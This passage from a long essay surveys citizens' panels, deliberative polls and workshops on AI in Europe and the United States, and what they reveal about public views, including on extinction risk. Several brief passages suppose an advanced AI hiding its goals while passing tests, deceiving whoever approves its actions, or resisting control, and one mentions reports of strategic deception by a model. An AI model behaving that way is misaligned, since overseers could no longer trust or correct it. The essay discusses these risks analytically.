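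Their strongest demand on control was to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that people take part in a decision for which an AI system is used. Members wanted people to be involved throughout, not only to sign off the result. They thought AI should not prescribe drugs on its own. In war, they could accept a machine's decision if humans intervened at the input stage, checked its data and remained responsible. They even thought that a machine without emotions might sometimes choose to stay out of a conflict, which would do little to reassure anyone who fears that AI systems will acquire goals of their own.

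The other messages covered work, education, research, deepfakes, the environment, economic power and Europe's place in the world. On the final Sunday, members voted on each message separately, and nearly all of them backed every one. The organisers printed the objections. One member thought that making polluters pay for the energy AI uses would mostly punish research, and others felt they knew too little about the economy to have a message on it. In the printed objections, no member complained that the panel had overlooked a catastrophe.

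The British panel had the most direct contact with the debate about advanced AI. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, organised it in six weeks to coincide with the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The summit focused on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Panel members watched a recording of its closing plenary but spent more of their time at the AI Fringe (2023), a separate series of events that set out to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety.

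Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023) reports that panel members' priority questions were about where AI fits into the kind of lives people value. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes how they wrote a "postcard from the future", set in a 2028 where AI is going well. They imagined progress in cancer research, better harvests, affordable housing and less time in front of screens. One line reads "Because of good education about AI, the future is not frightening." The bulletin mentions no similar postcard about AI going badly.

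Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, list the panel's seven recommendations. These include a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, experts and governments, training for people whose work changes, and a continuing national conversation. The panel also wanted AI developers to keep something like an aircraft's flight recorder, protecting their trade secrets but sharing the record when things went wrong. This is a sensible idea for accidents that people survive and can investigate. The global body might also be useful against extreme risks, but the panel wanted it so that the public could take part and regulators, including those in poorer countries, could cooperate.

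### Questions that exclude other questions

The University of Tübingen's *"AI and Freedom" citizens' council* (2025) describes a council with a narrower task. Its central question was how the scientific community and society can work together to shape the future of AI research. The university randomly selected about 40 residents of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, taking account of gender, age, education and ethnic background, and they met from September to November 2024. The question presupposes that AI research will continue, so members could have objected to some of it only by going beyond their brief.

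Schild interviewed three of the members for *Finally having a say on AI*. The members had argued most intensively about health data. They liked the idea of using anonymised records to make the health system cheaper and more efficient, but many worried about who would have access, so they recommended an infrastructure for secure data donation. Where they couldn't agree on a sentence, they recorded the dissenting votes. In March 2025 they gave the state's science minister nine recommendations on how to involve citizens better in AI research and development. One member, Robin Schleser, said that the minister felt vindicated but had no concrete plans for anything new.

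Neither the university's interview nor Schild's mentions superintelligence or extinction. When Schild asked whether there had been room for emotion, Isabelle Rienhardt, a travel agent, said that her profession would quite likely die out. She added that she had not yet heard anyone say, "My God, it's all going to be bad."

The organisers of a jury in Brussels deliberately excluded the most basic question. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes the jury, which considered an AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. The system was imaginary, with no data, algorithm or plan to use it. This future is mild by the standards of this subject, but losing heating would be serious for a family, and the system would hand a serious decision to a machine.

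About 100 people volunteered after online and street campaigns, and the organisers drew 20 of them. Fourteen attended the first eight-hour session, 12 the second and nine the third. By the end, the jury was too small to represent Brussels, however well the original 20 were chosen.

The jurors gave no verdict on whether the city should use such a system. They produced seven principles for how it should behave:

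- It must guarantee everyone's primary needs.
- It must redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people.
- It must not cut anyone off before validating the situation.
- It must exclude certain discriminatory data.
- It must collect and process as little data as it can while still working.
- It must give access to its algorithms, in common language, so that people can audit them.
- It must take users' objections into account.

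Pop Stefanija and Heyman had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all, because the jury was part of a research project about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The researchers themselves think the jury risked producing the same kind of abstract list that committees of experts write, but attributed to residents.

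Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would make decisions, but nobody could tell them. Writing fiction partly compensated for this lack of information. In the third session, each juror wrote a utopian or dystopian story of up to 15 lines about life with the system, stating when and where it took place, who was there and what happened. The image generator DALL-E then illustrated the stories. Pop Stefanija and Heyman found that the stories helped jurors imagine other people's circumstances and decide what the system must not do.

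The stories were also limited because jurors had to imagine the technology already in use, even in the dystopias. They could describe it failing badly, but the exercise did not invite them to imagine that Brussels had managed the shortage another way. The pictures probably mattered less, since they illustrated stories that jurors had already written. No second jury worked from plain descriptions, so it is impossible to say how much the stories or the pictures changed the seven principles.

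The question that facilitators were supposed to discourage came up anyway in another exercise, where jurors had to choose which of two fictional households should get electricity, with very little information about either. The task was hypothetical, but the discussion became emotional, and jurors appealed to solidarity and the needs of vulnerable people. Pop Stefanija and Heyman read the discussion as an implicit conclusion that some dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve, which is close to an answer to the excluded question.

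### How experts and exercises shape the results

Experts can influence a panel by their choice of topics, even if they don't argue for a position. In Switzerland, Salathé's introduction covered open AI models and Swiss initiatives. The members later asked the government for lasting funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open language model. EPFL had organised the assembly, helped pay for it and provided the main speaker.

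This looks bad, but the members may well have wanted the funding anyway. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents highly trusted universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That score is good evidence that the speakers seemed fair on the subjects they covered. It is much weaker evidence about subjects that never came up, because members who heard no talk on loss of control had little reason to miss it.

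The British organisers, Tennison and Davies, argue that stories about AI should be hopeful rather than fearful, and that talk of "frontier" technology makes it harder for people to judge what they want from it. They report that fear was the main emotion among panel members at the start, but that members became more hopeful after trying the tools and finding, for example, that ChatGPT couldn't answer a question about that day's weather. Chatbots can now search the web, so someone whose fear had faded because of what AI couldn't do in 2023 might have reason to reconsider.

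The Belgian demonstrations have a similar problem. They avoided a lecture about what matters in AI, but the choice of 15 existing applications also set an agenda. A member could watch them all and learn a good deal about diagnosis and deepfakes without hearing the argument that a much more capable system might resist control. The experts also influenced what the panel wrote. The panel cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that 7% of jobs will disappear, and reports learning that one video with 14 billion views had used as much energy as all the households in Ghent use in a year.

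The best evidence that a single exercise can change the agenda comes from a council in Tübingen. For two sessions, its members mostly struggled to understand what experts told them about AI. In the third, the organisers took them on an "imaginary journey" through their own daily lives and asked what they would like to automate and which technology kept annoying them. Patrick Klügel, who led the project, says that people who had never spoken before, most of them women, then spoke up. The council began to discuss care, planning family meals and dealing with public offices. Some of these people might have spoken up in a third session anyway, but the new topics match the exercise too closely for that to be the whole explanation. An imaginary journey to a world with superintelligence might have shifted the discussion just as strongly in another direction.

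Panels can recommend more public participation without an expert suggesting it. The British panel did hear from Marietje Schaake, a Stanford researcher who had called at the summit for AI advisory bodies to include randomly selected citizens, before it recommended giving citizens a central role in decisions about AI. But the Swiss members also proposed citizens' assemblies, and the Belgians wanted another panel on the economy. People who have just spent several days on a panel, and mostly enjoyed it, tend to support the use of panels.

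### What silence about extinction can mean

These panels are weak evidence that ordinary people stop worrying about extinction and turn to jobs and deepfakes once they are well informed, because most of the panels would probably have made much the same recommendations even if their members had been quite worried about extinction.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a panel's members dismiss the risk of extinction and that they take it seriously. If they dismiss it, they leave it out of their report 95% of the time. If they take it seriously but have to write practical proposals for a national government, they might still leave it out 80% of the time. The probability that the members of a silent panel dismissed the risk is then

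0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

which is barely more than the 50% we started with. If the organisers had asked about extinction directly, members who took it seriously might leave it out only 10% of the time, and the same silence would raise the probability to about 90%.

By this standard, the Brussels jury is no evidence of what members thought about extinction, because nobody discussing an electricity allocator had a reason to mention it. The Tübingen council is very weak evidence, and Rienhardt's remark is one person's impression. In Switzerland, there is some evidence that members did care. If they were as worried as the survey respondents, about 25 of the 40 would have been very or extremely concerned about uncontrollable AI on the first morning. The organisers don't name the theme that the assembly dropped on the third day, and small-group discussions were confidential, so members may have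 debated the subject and set it aside.

Belgium is the hardest case to explain away because the panel's members chose their own themes, could propose additions on the final morning and had their objections printed. They wanted Europe to invest more in AI, decide faster and compete with other major powers, and they worried that global agreements might slow European development. People who thought that more capable AI could kill everyone would be unlikely to ask for this, unless they believed that European AI would be much safer. Members' average agreement that AI's development worried them also fell, from 3.5 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, while their trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8.

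So the Belgian members probably didn't regard extinction as a pressing danger. It is less clear that they had considered it and found it unlikely, since they never had to respond to the argument for it and were thinking mainly about the next five years. The averages are also a poor guide to what the panel wanted done. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, which is close to complete disagreement, yet the same people approved a message warning of significant risks to work and asking governments to prepare for them.

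A one-off panel with a fixed deadline will usually favour problems with a familiar remedy. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a standing British assembly on AI and society, which would have time to return to the other problems. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk society is prepared to bear, but none of these five groups had to say what chance of catastrophe it would accept. Organisers who prefer a broader question could still ask members to list the dangers they discussed but left out of their recommendations, with a reason for each. The recommendations alone would not show whether members thought a danger was too unlikely, thought it was not a matter for their government, or ran out of time.

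## Opinions measured before and after discussion

Asking people the same questions before and after a discussion can reveal views that a panel's recommendations leave out. Researchers have done this for AI in at least ten countries. The only such survey about extinction appears to be of an audience that listened to a talk but did not deliberate. The surveys of people who did deliberate covered chatbots, software that acts for its user, and decisions by public offices.

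### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

With a control group, researchers can estimate how far answers would have changed without the discussion. They subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, provide the figures for an example, from a deliberative poll that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held with the technology company Meta in October 2023. One proposal would let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user. American participants rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and their average fell from 5.11 before the discussions to 4.15 afterwards. In the control group, the average also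 fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. The effect is therefore

(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

More than a third of the participants' change in opinion would probably have happened without any discussion. On some questions, people who had no discussion changed almost as much as the participants did. For example, German participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell by 0.69 points, while support among Germans who had no discussion fell by 0.50. The 0.19-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

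The method assumes that both groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount if nobody had met. This may not hold, because the lab invited 968 Americans to the discussions and 393 came, while the comparison group only had to fill in a second questionnaire. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be readier to change their minds than people who aren't. A second survey of the 575 who stayed away would have helped to check this assumption.

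### An hour on extinction at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the audience's answers about the risk before and after the event. The event addressed human extinction, but audience members were not required to discuss their reasons with one another.

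Participants answered anonymously, 129 before the event and 113 after it. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people who did both. The first question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Participants chose from seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore give a high answer and still think extinction unlikely. The other two questions were how confident participants were in that estimate and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

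| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share who put it at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Share very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Share who agreed it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Share who strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The jump in the median overstates the change. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The median moves by a whole range, here 20 percentage points, when the middle response shifts to the next range. The mean, which rose by about 6 points, is the better summary.

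Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people who change their answer tend to move up than if they are equally likely to move either way. The ratio slightly overstates the evidence because they chose the upward tendency that fits the data best, but chance is still a very implausible explanation. The calculation does not show why people changed their answers.

Newcomers to the subject moved most:

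| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. People who already knew the arguments probably had little reason to change their minds on hearing them again. However, participants reported their familiarity only after the event, and those whose views had just changed may have been more inclined to say they had known little before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could make better use of the objections Kestin raised, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. They may be right, but only two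 experts lowered their estimates.

Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people genuinely updated their beliefs. But a good speaker can produce the same effect in listeners who haven't yet heard the other side argued well. Experts disagree widely on this question, so spending an hour on it might reasonably leave a person less sure.

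The missing control group matters less than usual in one respect: only about an hour separated the two surveys, so the week's news can't explain the shift. But people who answer the same questions again just after hearing an author argue for a conclusion know which answers the author hopes for. Anonymity removes only some of the pressure to give those answers. The audience heard objections that Kestin had collected beforehand, but nobody was on stage to defend the opposite view. A useful comparison group would have heard an equally good speaker argue that extinction is very unlikely. A third survey some months later would have shown whether the shift lasted.

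The audience had also chosen to attend. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who saw the same sentence in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their median estimate of the risk was about ten times that of AI researchers in an earlier survey. The audience's views are therefore a poor guide to those of the general public. The changes in their views are somewhat more useful, because they suggest that an hour with an advocate can raise an interested newcomer's estimate by about ten percentage points. People who would never attend such a talk might be harder to persuade, or they might be easier to persuade because they have thought less about the subject.

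### Chatbots in four countries

Stanford's deliberative polls have the control groups and the discussion that the Harvard event lacked, but the futures they cover are so mild that they barely differ from the present. The 2023 poll brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of video discussions in groups of about ten. Software facilitated the discussions, and experts with competing views answered the groups' questions.

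The largest effect in each country came from these proposals:

| Country | What chatbots should do | Participants | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without telling the user | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Rely mainly on organisations from the user's country | 5.32 → 5.80 | 6.02 → 5.49 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | +0.99 |
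| United States | Use past conversations without telling the user | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

The largest German effect is somewhat suspect. Participants became half a point more favourable to national sources, while the control group, for no obvious reason, became half a point less favourable, so half of the effect comes from people who took no part in the discussions. The two groups also differed more at the start in Germany than in any other country, on 13 of 36 proposals, which makes it harder to believe that their opinions would have changed by the same amount without the discussions.

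The finding that people cared more about user consent after a weekend of discussion is more convincing because it recurs across countries. Support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries, while support for using them when the user knows and can delete them rose in all four. Both changes were statistically significant in every country but Germany.

Most opinions showed no clear change after discussion. Chang and colleagues compared opinions on 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons showed a statistically significant change. Chance alone would produce about seven. Discussion had no clear effect in any of the four countries on opinions about whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their answers, although Brazilian participants had started out strongly in favour (7.01) and Germans slightly against (4.04).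 It also had no clear effect on opinions about whether chatbots should rely mainly on recognised authorities such as the World Health Organization. The lab rightly points out that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of hearing counterarguments is also a considered judgement. But the Brazilian and German figures give little reason to hope that deliberation will bring countries closer together on AI.

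Participants' general opinion of AI improved, with the share who thought it has a positive impact rising from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. The tables for the control group cover only the proposals, so some of this increase might have happened without the discussions. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose by between 7 and 12 percentage points during the study, and this experience may explain some of the new optimism.

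Participants remained critical of chatbots in some ways. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, but in Brazil, agreement that chatbots will cost students their ability to think critically fell by about 7 points. CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the lab, quotes the lab's associate director, Alice Siu, as saying that the shift towards a positive view was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI. Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is unclear how much such shifts vary with traits like age, education and income.

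*Sociotechnical Imaginaries of AI and Its Associated Factors*, by Fan, Lee and Siu, used the same polls to study how people imagine the future of AI. Participants wanted a future in which users give their consent and keep their privacy, and they wanted to avoid one in which AI violates human rights and replaces human interaction. Neither is nearly as extreme as general abundance or extinction, which is unsurprising because participants had spent a weekend discussing whether a chatbot may remember a conversation. Budapest students who were free to imagine any future had described robot wars and machine dictatorships. The polls are therefore good evidence of what people want from chatbots, but poor evidence of how far their hopes and fears for AI extend.

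### Agents, wearables and a Colorado law

A year later, the lab and Meta ran a similar poll on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with around 900 participants and 1,000 controls in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants' sense of AI's benefits increased greatly in several countries. After discussion, more participants agreed that agents save companies time, and fewer thought that more proactive agents are intrusive. But fewer also believed that AI will make people less lonely, a claim that had gained support in all four countries in 2023.

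Participants knew more about AI by the end, but they still found technical points difficult, such as the tendency of AI systems to generate false information. This is a reason for caution about future deliberation on extreme AI, because the argument that a capable system might hide its goals is at least as hard to follow. People would need to understand it well enough to accept or reject it for good reasons.

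In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash in which 503 people from India and the United States deliberated about AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that ask users about their culture over agents that guess it from location or language.

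Neither summary gives the size of any shift, so it is hard to judge how much of this came from the discussion. Much of it may have been there already. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* surveyed more than a thousand people who had not deliberated, and its findings fed into the forum. Around eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that makes them slower. The forum may have added a greater willingness to hand over risky tasks when approval was required, but only the before-and-after figures could confirm that.

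Siu has announced a second industry forum on agents for 2026, with more companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes a poll the lab conducted with Meta of 300 Americans and 250 Indians on AI-powered wearable devices. The poll covered privacy and user controls, which are even further from extreme futures than agents are.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll was about rules for AI rather than products. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI and consumers. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not systems that generate text or images. Participants talked about AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, about consumer rights, and about the legal duties of companies that build or use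 such algorithms. Control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans answered the same questions.

Colorado had only 52 participants and 67 controls, so only a large shift would stand out. If half of all Coloradans supported a proposal and discussion had no effect, the two groups could still easily differ by up to 18 percentage points by chance. For the national groups, the figure is about 9 points. The first survey usually reduces this noise because it records each person's starting opinion, but an effect the size of the American gain in optimism in 2023, less than 5 points, would probably go unnoticed in either sample.

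### Learning about algorithms in Norway

The clearest increase in support comes from two online events held in Norway in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people to consider three decisions that AI might help with: where refugees should settle, whom the welfare service should invite to a meeting about returning from sick leave, and which prisoners should get parole. These decisions are serious for the people concerned, but using an algorithm to help with them is a mild scenario compared with extreme AI futures.

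The control group was better than Stanford's. According to Arnesen, in *Enhancing public sector AI*, the organisers divided 207 people into two groups, and one of them discussed carbon capture and storage instead of AI. Both groups had agreed to spend five hours in an online discussion, read briefing papers and questioned experts, so neither enthusiasm for such events nor the pleasure of taking part can easily explain a difference between them. The paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means neither support nor opposition and 5 means "support somewhat":

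| Decision | Discussed AI | Discussed carbon capture | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

These are large effects for five hours. The average participant went from near indifference to mild support on refugees and sick leave. Support rose most for parole, but it remained the least popular use, and the average participant ended halfway between indifference and mild support.

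The participants were unusually well educated. Sixty-one percent had higher education, compared with 37% of the 24,001 people the organisers drew from the population register. Arnesen and colleagues found essentially the same effects after reweighting the results for age, gender and county, but they did not correct for education.

Participants also reported knowing more about AI, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale relative to the control group. Arnesen and colleagues present the results as experimental support for a link between knowledge and approval. The event raised both, but this doesn't prove that knowledge produced the approval. Participants may have warmed to AI because the experts seemed sensible or because others in their group were relaxed about it, and they may have rated their knowledge more highly because they had just spent an afternoon on the subject. To separate these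 explanations, researchers would have to give some people only the briefing and others the discussion as well. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments that separated the components of deliberative polling in this way, and researchers could do the same for AI.

### More worried or less?

The Harvard audience left more worried about AI, while the participants in Norway and in Stanford's polls generally left more favourable to it. One person could easily hold both views, thinking that an algorithm would place refugees well but fearing that a far more capable system could kill everyone. The polls' published results include no question about extinction, so they can't show that discussion reduces that fear.

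Still, the material that people received probably explains much of the difference in direction. People who know little about AI seem to be swayed by the first detailed account they hear, whichever one that is. Newcomers shifted most at Harvard, towards greater fear, and Siu's remark suggests that newcomers also shifted most in Stanford's 2023 poll, towards greater optimism. If discussing AI were calming or alarming in itself, they should have moved the same way in both. The Belgian panel also fits this explanation, since it began with demonstrations of working applications and ended up less worried.

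Stanford's briefings were not necessarily biased, and academics and civil society groups checked those for the agents forum for balance and accuracy. But as in Switzerland and Belgium, the choice of topics matters too. Participants weighed the arguments for and against an agent that asks for approval, in a forum whose partners included companies that build AI. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's call for papers for a 2026 symposium, lists the obstacles people face in adopting AI among its main subjects. That framing can make people's reluctance look like a problem to solve, when it might also be a sound judgement.

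It would take the lab little extra work to test how the material influences opinions. In its next poll on agents, it could add the Harvard question about extinction to the questionnaires before and after discussion. It could also give half of the small groups, chosen at random, an extra briefing with the best arguments for and against the danger of losing control of AI. Answers from the other groups would show whether a weekend spent discussing convenience and consent changes people's fear of extinction.

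A rise in worry among the other groups would not prove that their briefing was slanted. Suppose someone has never thought about extinction from AI and puts the chance at 0.1% because the idea sounds like a film plot. After hearing the strongest case on each side, that person might find the sceptics more persuasive and still raise their estimate to 2%, twenty times what it was.

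## Autonomy, reliability and performance: the conditions people name

Someone can put the chance of extinction at 2% without saying what kind of AI they have in mind. They may think extinction could happen only if AI systems acted without human direction. That is a precondition, something that must be true for the future to happen at all. They may also say they would allow a powerful AI system only if a person could stop it. That is a condition of acceptance, which must be met before the use or development of AI is acceptable.

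A precondition is a claim about how the world works, so evidence can show that it is false. A condition of acceptance is a demand, and people can reasonably stick to it and go without the technology even if evidence shows that it is expensive or impossible to meet.

People can mention autonomy as a precondition of a future or as part of a condition for accepting it. In 2018, residents of the Karlsruhe area in Germany hoped that self-driving cars would give children and old people more freedom. A child can travel alone only if the car needs no driver, so the car's autonomy is a precondition of that future. The residents also wondered whether children should travel alone in one. Someone who answered "only if an adult can stop it remotely" would be setting a condition of acceptance that limits the same autonomy. A researcher who noted only that autonomy mattered to these people wouldn't know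 whether they wanted more or less of it.

Most of the evidence on such conditions comes from five exercises:

| Exercise | People | What they did | Future under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, October 2018 | 41 volunteers | Talked in small groups for a day | Self-driving vehicles, digital work, technology in care |
| United States, June 2023 | 1,000 people matched to the population | Voted online between pairs of statements | Safe AI, with no date |
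| Cambridge and Liverpool, September 2024 | 40 people with varied backgrounds | Met for a day in each city, with AI specialists | AI in public services |
| Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, late 2024 | 47 people, many active in their communities | Attended a series of workshops | AI for the public good |
| Southampton, December 2024 and January 2025 | 14 people | Built models and completed stories | Personal AI agents in 2035 |

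These futures are mild, and none of the organisers asked what AI would have to be like to bring about general abundance or human extinction. Applying the answers to those extremes is therefore an inference, which works better for some answers than for others.

The Karlsruhe organisers' report, *Bürgerdialog „Autonome Technologien im europäischen Kontext“* (Brändle, Woll and colleagues, 2020), lists preconditions for two of the three topics. Self-driving vehicles would need redesigned roads, uniform European traffic rules, a workable business model and fares below the cost of private transport. They would also have to fit in with vulnerable road users. Technology in care would need a great deal of money, and participants feared that only some families could afford it. The report has no such list for work, the third topic, but participants thought people would benefit from digital work only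 if working hours fell and the basic structure of the economy changed.

Hardly any of these preconditions concern how clever the machines are. The group that invented Kai's world in Berlin also took the technology for granted and argued about society. In Karlsruhe, the focus on society may partly reflect the fact that researchers who study the social effects of technology moderated every table. The organisers made no recordings, and their lists don't show how many people held each view.

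### Autonomy

People in these exercises seldom objected to machines acting alone unless the machines were making important decisions about people. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) reports that participants in Cambridge and Liverpool often used the word "co-pilot". They thought an AI system could look for signs of cancer in a scan, but a person should assess the result and decide what to do. They didn't want AI to make decisions in criminal justice, or to influence parole by predicting who will reoffend. They were much more relaxed about AI that manages hospital appointments, and some saw no need to consult the public about it. Similarly, participants in Stanford's forum on AI agents wanted users to approve an agent's riskier actions.

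The Karlsruhe groups that discussed care wanted technology to support human agency, asking for "technology for autonomy instead of autonomous technology". They thought technology could help old people live at home for longer, but that autonomous systems might take decisions away from them.

Some people wanted AI that acts on its own rather than a co-pilot. CCAIS's *AI Otherwise*, a workbook from a British research project on citizen-centric AI, shows what 14 people in Southampton made from Lego, modelling clay and scrap paper. One of them imagined a robot that explores wherever someone puts it, in a forest or an office, and learns to make its own decisions. The maker didn't want to collect a lot of data for it, but the workbook doesn't mention them wanting a way to stop it. Another agent would take a budget and some facts about a friend, then choose and deliver a present. Because the organisers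 had asked for agents, participants naturally gave their designs tasks to carry out.

Autonomy makes both extreme futures more plausible. An AI system that waits for permission before every action could not easily take over, unless it could deceive or persuade the person who gives permission. A world of abundance also needs systems that act without constant approval. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), members of the public thought it fairly likely that AI would be able to optimise itself within ten years, and rated the prospect slightly negatively.

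Suppose 10,000 AI agents run laboratories and factories, and each makes 100 decisions an hour. If a person takes one minute to approve a decision, approving all of them requires

10,000 × 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 16,700 people

working without a break. If people approve only the riskiest 1% of decisions, about 170 are enough. But someone has to pick out that 1%, and at this speed the "someone" would probably be another AI system. A strict demand for human approval can therefore rule out the good future, while a looser one gives up some of the protection. Participants in these exercises didn't have to make this choice, because a teacher can easily check the homework that AI has marked.

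### Reliability

When people talked about reliability, they mostly meant accurate data and machines that don't break down. In Karlsruhe, participants worried about technical failures and hackers, and wanted a guarantee for cars whose manufacturer stops supporting the software. One Southampton participant imagined that a household assistant might glitch and cook the rubbish instead of taking it out.

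Some participants saw that a reliable machine is not enough. The Karlsruhe groups pointed out that care homes lack the staff to respond to automatic alarms, so a resident who falls may get no help even if a sensor detects the fall.

How reliable a system has to be depends on what a mistake would do. Some participants in Cambridge and Liverpool accepted errors from facial recognition if it also caught dangerous criminals. Others wanted it to be much more accurate if a mistake could send an innocent person to prison. By the same reasoning, a system whose failure could kill everyone would have to meet an extraordinarily high standard, and a few years of reliable operation would not show that it did.

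Reliability makes the good future more plausible and serious accidents less likely. Its effect on the fear that AI will take over is less obvious. A machine that makes basic mistakes is unlikely to defeat humanity, but a capable system that hides its goals might behave perfectly in every test and seem reliable to its users until it acted on them.

*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reports that many participants in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton mentioned recent news about OpenAI's o1 model and its potential for strategic deception. But people in Cambridge and Liverpool asked for remedies such as representative data, diverse design teams and strong protection against hackers, which would do little to reveal an AI's hidden goal.

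### Performance, and how quickly opinions about it expire

Performance is how well an AI system can do a task at its best. People seldom separate it from how consistently the system does the task, and neither did the organisers of the American vote described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Participants chose between pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public, and OpenAI had agreed to consider the results. The organisers sorted 136 statements into 15 categories, and the category covering both performance and truthfulness came fifth.

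Six of the voters later joined a discussion with OpenAI. They feared that people would trust unreliable AI and make bad decisions, but also that people would rely on very capable AI and stop thinking for themselves. One compared the second fear to the way satellite navigation has replaced the ability to remember a route. Another expected that AI would eventually make every decision better than people do, that governments would rely on it, and that people would lose control over their lives. "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot," this person said.

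This is close to an existential risk, but it requires no malfunction or hostile machine. People hand over control because the AI is good at its job. An AI that capable could also cure dementia, so high performance makes both extremes more plausible. Anyone who thinks AI will never be that capable can dismiss both, so it matters when they formed that opinion.

People compared human abilities with those of the AI they knew about at the time. In October 2018, participants in Karlsruhe thought that human skill was irreplaceable for some tasks, such as sensing a patient's mood. In September 2024, a participant in Cambridge said that a doctor who met a patient face to face could probably spot a drinking problem that the patient would leave out of an online questionnaire. A few months later, an asylum seeker in Belfast was scared that the Home Office might use AI to decide applications, because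 AI lacked "the emotion and critical thinking of a human".

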